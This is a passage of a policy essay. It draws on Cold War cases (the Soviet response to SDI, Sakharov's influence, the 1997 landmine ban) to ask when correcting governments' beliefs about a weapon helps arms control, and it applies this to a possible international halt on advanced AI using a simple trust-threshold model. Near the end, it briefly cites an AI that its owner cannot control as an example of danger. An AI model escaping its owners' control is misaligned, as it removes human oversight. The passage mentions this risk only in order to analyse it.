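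*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that before Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, his scientists had told him that decoys and multiple warheads could easily and cheaply defeat SDI. The two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on strict limits on SDI despite his scientists' advice, and Reagan refused. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan described the Soviet proposals as a package focused on killing SDI, and Westwick thinks the Soviet fixation on SDI gave American negotiators leverage.

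On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without waiting for limits on SDI. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, partly credits Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile. Two weeks earlier, at a forum that von Hippel helped organise, Sakharov had argued that SDI would never matter much militarily and that Moscow should seek missile cuts anyway. Gorbachev later wrote that the forum had greatly impressed him.

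The internal papers suggest that politics mattered more. In a collection from the National Security Archive (2019), the strongest argument for the change is a memo that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote the day before the decision. Yakovlev wrote little about SDI. He argued that only a major new offer could win an agreement in Reagan's last two years, and that it would offset the bad impression new Soviet nuclear tests would make in Europe. Gorbachev and his foreign minister made much the same points to the Politburo. But Yakovlev also implied that the concession would not harm Soviet security, which anyone who expected SDI to work would have found hard to accept. The scientists may therefore have made the concession acceptable without being the reason for it.

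Podvig puts more weight on the detailed engineering of countermeasures. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on them. The resulting plans included missiles whose engines burned out sooner, missiles that rotated so a laser could not keep heating one spot, and missiles that split into five to ten parts early in flight. Most used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts. However, the leaders received the finished plans in July 1987, five months after the decision on intermediate-range missiles, so only the earlier work on countermeasures could have influenced that decision.

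Soviet estimates of the cost of countermeasures varied widely. Velikhov said publicly that they would be twice as cost-effective as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. Gorbachev said a tenth of the American spending would be enough. Soviet leaders apparently didn't need a precise figure once they believed countermeasures would cost less than SDI.

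Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Westwick calls the story that Sakharov dispelled Soviet fears of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "mythology", because the Soviet government kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. By then the United States had reduced its commitment to SDI and was turning from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not attack the ground. Sakharov had not addressed the fear that SDI weapons could strike the ground from space, and that fear may have faded only because such weapons became less likely.

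### Landmines

Most armies in the early 1990s regarded anti-personnel mines as cheap and necessary. The International Committee of the Red Cross challenged this view in *Anti-Personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, of 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no conflict in which the mines alone played a major role in the outcome. Armies rarely managed to lay and map them properly in combat, and the mines often injured the troops who laid them. Dozens of officers from many countries endorsed the conclusions.

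In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning the mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas did not. American commanders said they needed mines to slow a North Korean advance on Seoul. The Red Cross study didn't really refute that argument, because a minefield that delays an attack for a day may be worth having even if it never decides a war.

The study's influence is hard to separate from that of the campaign against the mines, which publicised the thousands of civilians they killed and maimed each year. Many of the states that signed had little need for mines. The study probably helped ministers answer their generals, but it did not persuade the states that expected to use mines in a major war. Some of those it may have persuaded later changed their minds. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving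 the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

### When correcting a belief helps

| Case | Did the government trust the source? | Could it check the evidence? | Who gained from the old belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap (United States) | Yes, its own satellites | Yes for existing missiles, no for future ones | The Air Force and missile makers | The build-up continued |
| Anti-missile systems (Soviet Union) | Partly, through its own scientists | Yes, in its own trials | Military designers | A treaty |
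| Biological weapons (Soviet Union) | No | No | Weapons scientists and the army | Secret expansion |
| SDI (Soviet Union) | Yes, its own scientists | Partly, by studying its own countermeasures | The defence industry | A treaty on other weapons |
| Landmines (most signatories) | Yes, experienced officers | Yes, from past wars | Few powerful groups | A ban |

Trust in the source of a claim about a weapon matters because a rival would call its own weapon harmless whether or not it was. In 1986 American physicists told the State Department that orbiting lasers could attack the ground but would be much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan gave Gorbachev similar assurances at Reykjavik, but they had little effect. Gorbachev had written to Reagan the year before that neither side could rely on "assurances of good intentions".

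Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that AI beyond a halt threshold would be decisive. If its own scientists would report that AI is not decisive 90% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false, such a report should lower the government's estimate to 25%. If a rival would make the same claim 90% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, the claim should lower the estimate only to 59%. In the model of defection with the trust threshold p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that AI would be decisive, a government halts only if it thinks the chance of its rival halting is above that threshold. At 59%, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to halt. At 25%, it would halt if it put the chance of its rival halting above one in three.

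The evidence must also address the belief that drives the policy. Satellites corrected the count of existing missiles, but the worry was about future ones. Sakharov argued that SDI would not work as a defense, while some officials feared it could be used to attack.

In most of these cases, domestic groups with a stake in the old belief made it harder to correct, but they did not always win. Soviet weapons designers lost the arguments over anti-missile systems and SDI to leaders who already wanted an agreement. Rani likewise concludes that scientists could influence the ABM Treaty only because Soviet leaders had other reasons to favour it. Correcting a belief seems to work best by helping leaders who already want an agreement overcome opposition at home. There is little evidence in these cases that it made an unwilling leader want one.

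### Applying the conditions to AI

Neither Beijing nor Washington has much reason to believe the other's statements that advanced AI would not win a war. Each would listen more to its own scientists and officers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists already meet, could play the role that Pugwash did. But the Chinese scientists may not have the excellent access to their leaders that several Soviet participants in Pugwash had.

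Open-weight models make some claims easier to check. A Chinese military laboratory can run one against a copy of its own network, with defenders watching, and see how far the attack gets and how quickly the defenders recover. An American laboratory can do the same with the same model, so neither has to trust the other's results.

Such tests cannot show what AI beyond the threshold would do. Soviet engineers had the same difficulty with SDI, because they could not test a laser system that nobody had built. They studied what their own missiles could do against the kinds of defence the Americans might build. A government worried about AI could test whether its submarines stay hidden, whether launch orders arrive when its main networks are down, and whether its most important software can be formally verified. Good results would make it less afraid of a rival's future AI, even if it knew little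 about that AI. Such results would be less conclusive than the Soviet work, because known physics limits what an orbiting laser can do, while nobody can list everything a much more capable AI might try.

Laboratories, contractors and armed services can all gain from misstating the advantage, so it also matters who describes it. The Red Cross asked a retired brigadier to assess mines, and retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly supported a ban. Submarine commanders and military hackers might be similarly persuasive about AI, especially if they concluded that it threatened their work less than their superiors feared.

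They would also have to address fears of a brief operational advantage, such as in a war over Taiwan. Otherwise, they would reassure planners as little as the Red Cross study reassured American commanders in Korea.

### Two ways correction could backfire

Correcting beliefs about AI's military value could weaken the case for a halt. When Soviet leaders became less afraid of SDI, they stopped demanding limits on it as a condition for a treaty on other weapons, and signed the treaty. Their confidence helped them reach that agreement, but it also meant they no longer needed one on SDI. A government that stopped fearing its rival's AI might likewise lose interest in a halt and pursue easier agreements, such as one to keep AI out of nuclear command.

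An official who hears that AI is less powerful than expected may conclude that it is also safe, because the military advantage and the danger of losing control both come partly from how capable the system is. Landmines did not pose this problem, because the evidence that they rarely decided wars gave no reason to think they were less harmful to civilians.

In the model of defection, lowering a government's estimate of dominance, p, from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the trust it needs in its rival from 0.33 to 0.11. This assumes that a mutual race is dangerous and so has a payoff of 1. If the message that lowered p also convinced the government that a race was fairly safe, raising that payoff to 2, the trust needed would rise to 0.58, and a halt would be harder to reach than before. To avoid this, scientists would have to explain why AI could be of limited use to an army and still be dangerous. Clear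 examples are an AI that its owner cannot control and one that helps a small group make a pathogen.

The second risk is that an honest investigation finds a real advantage. In the example above, the government that starts out 60% confident that AI is decisive should expect a 52% chance that its scientists will report that it is, which would raise its estimate to 92%. Someone who starts at 10% should expect only a 17% chance of such a report. Sceptics should therefore be more confident than believers that an investigation will help a halt agreement, but neither can know the result beforehand.

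The investigation might also confirm a smaller advantage that rivals had only suspected, or show one side that it is further behind than it thought. When the United States publicly corrected its mistaken belief in a missile gap, it gave the Soviet Union a reason to act. In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Khrushchev already knew this, but after the announcement he could no longer bluff. The following May he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the imbalance.
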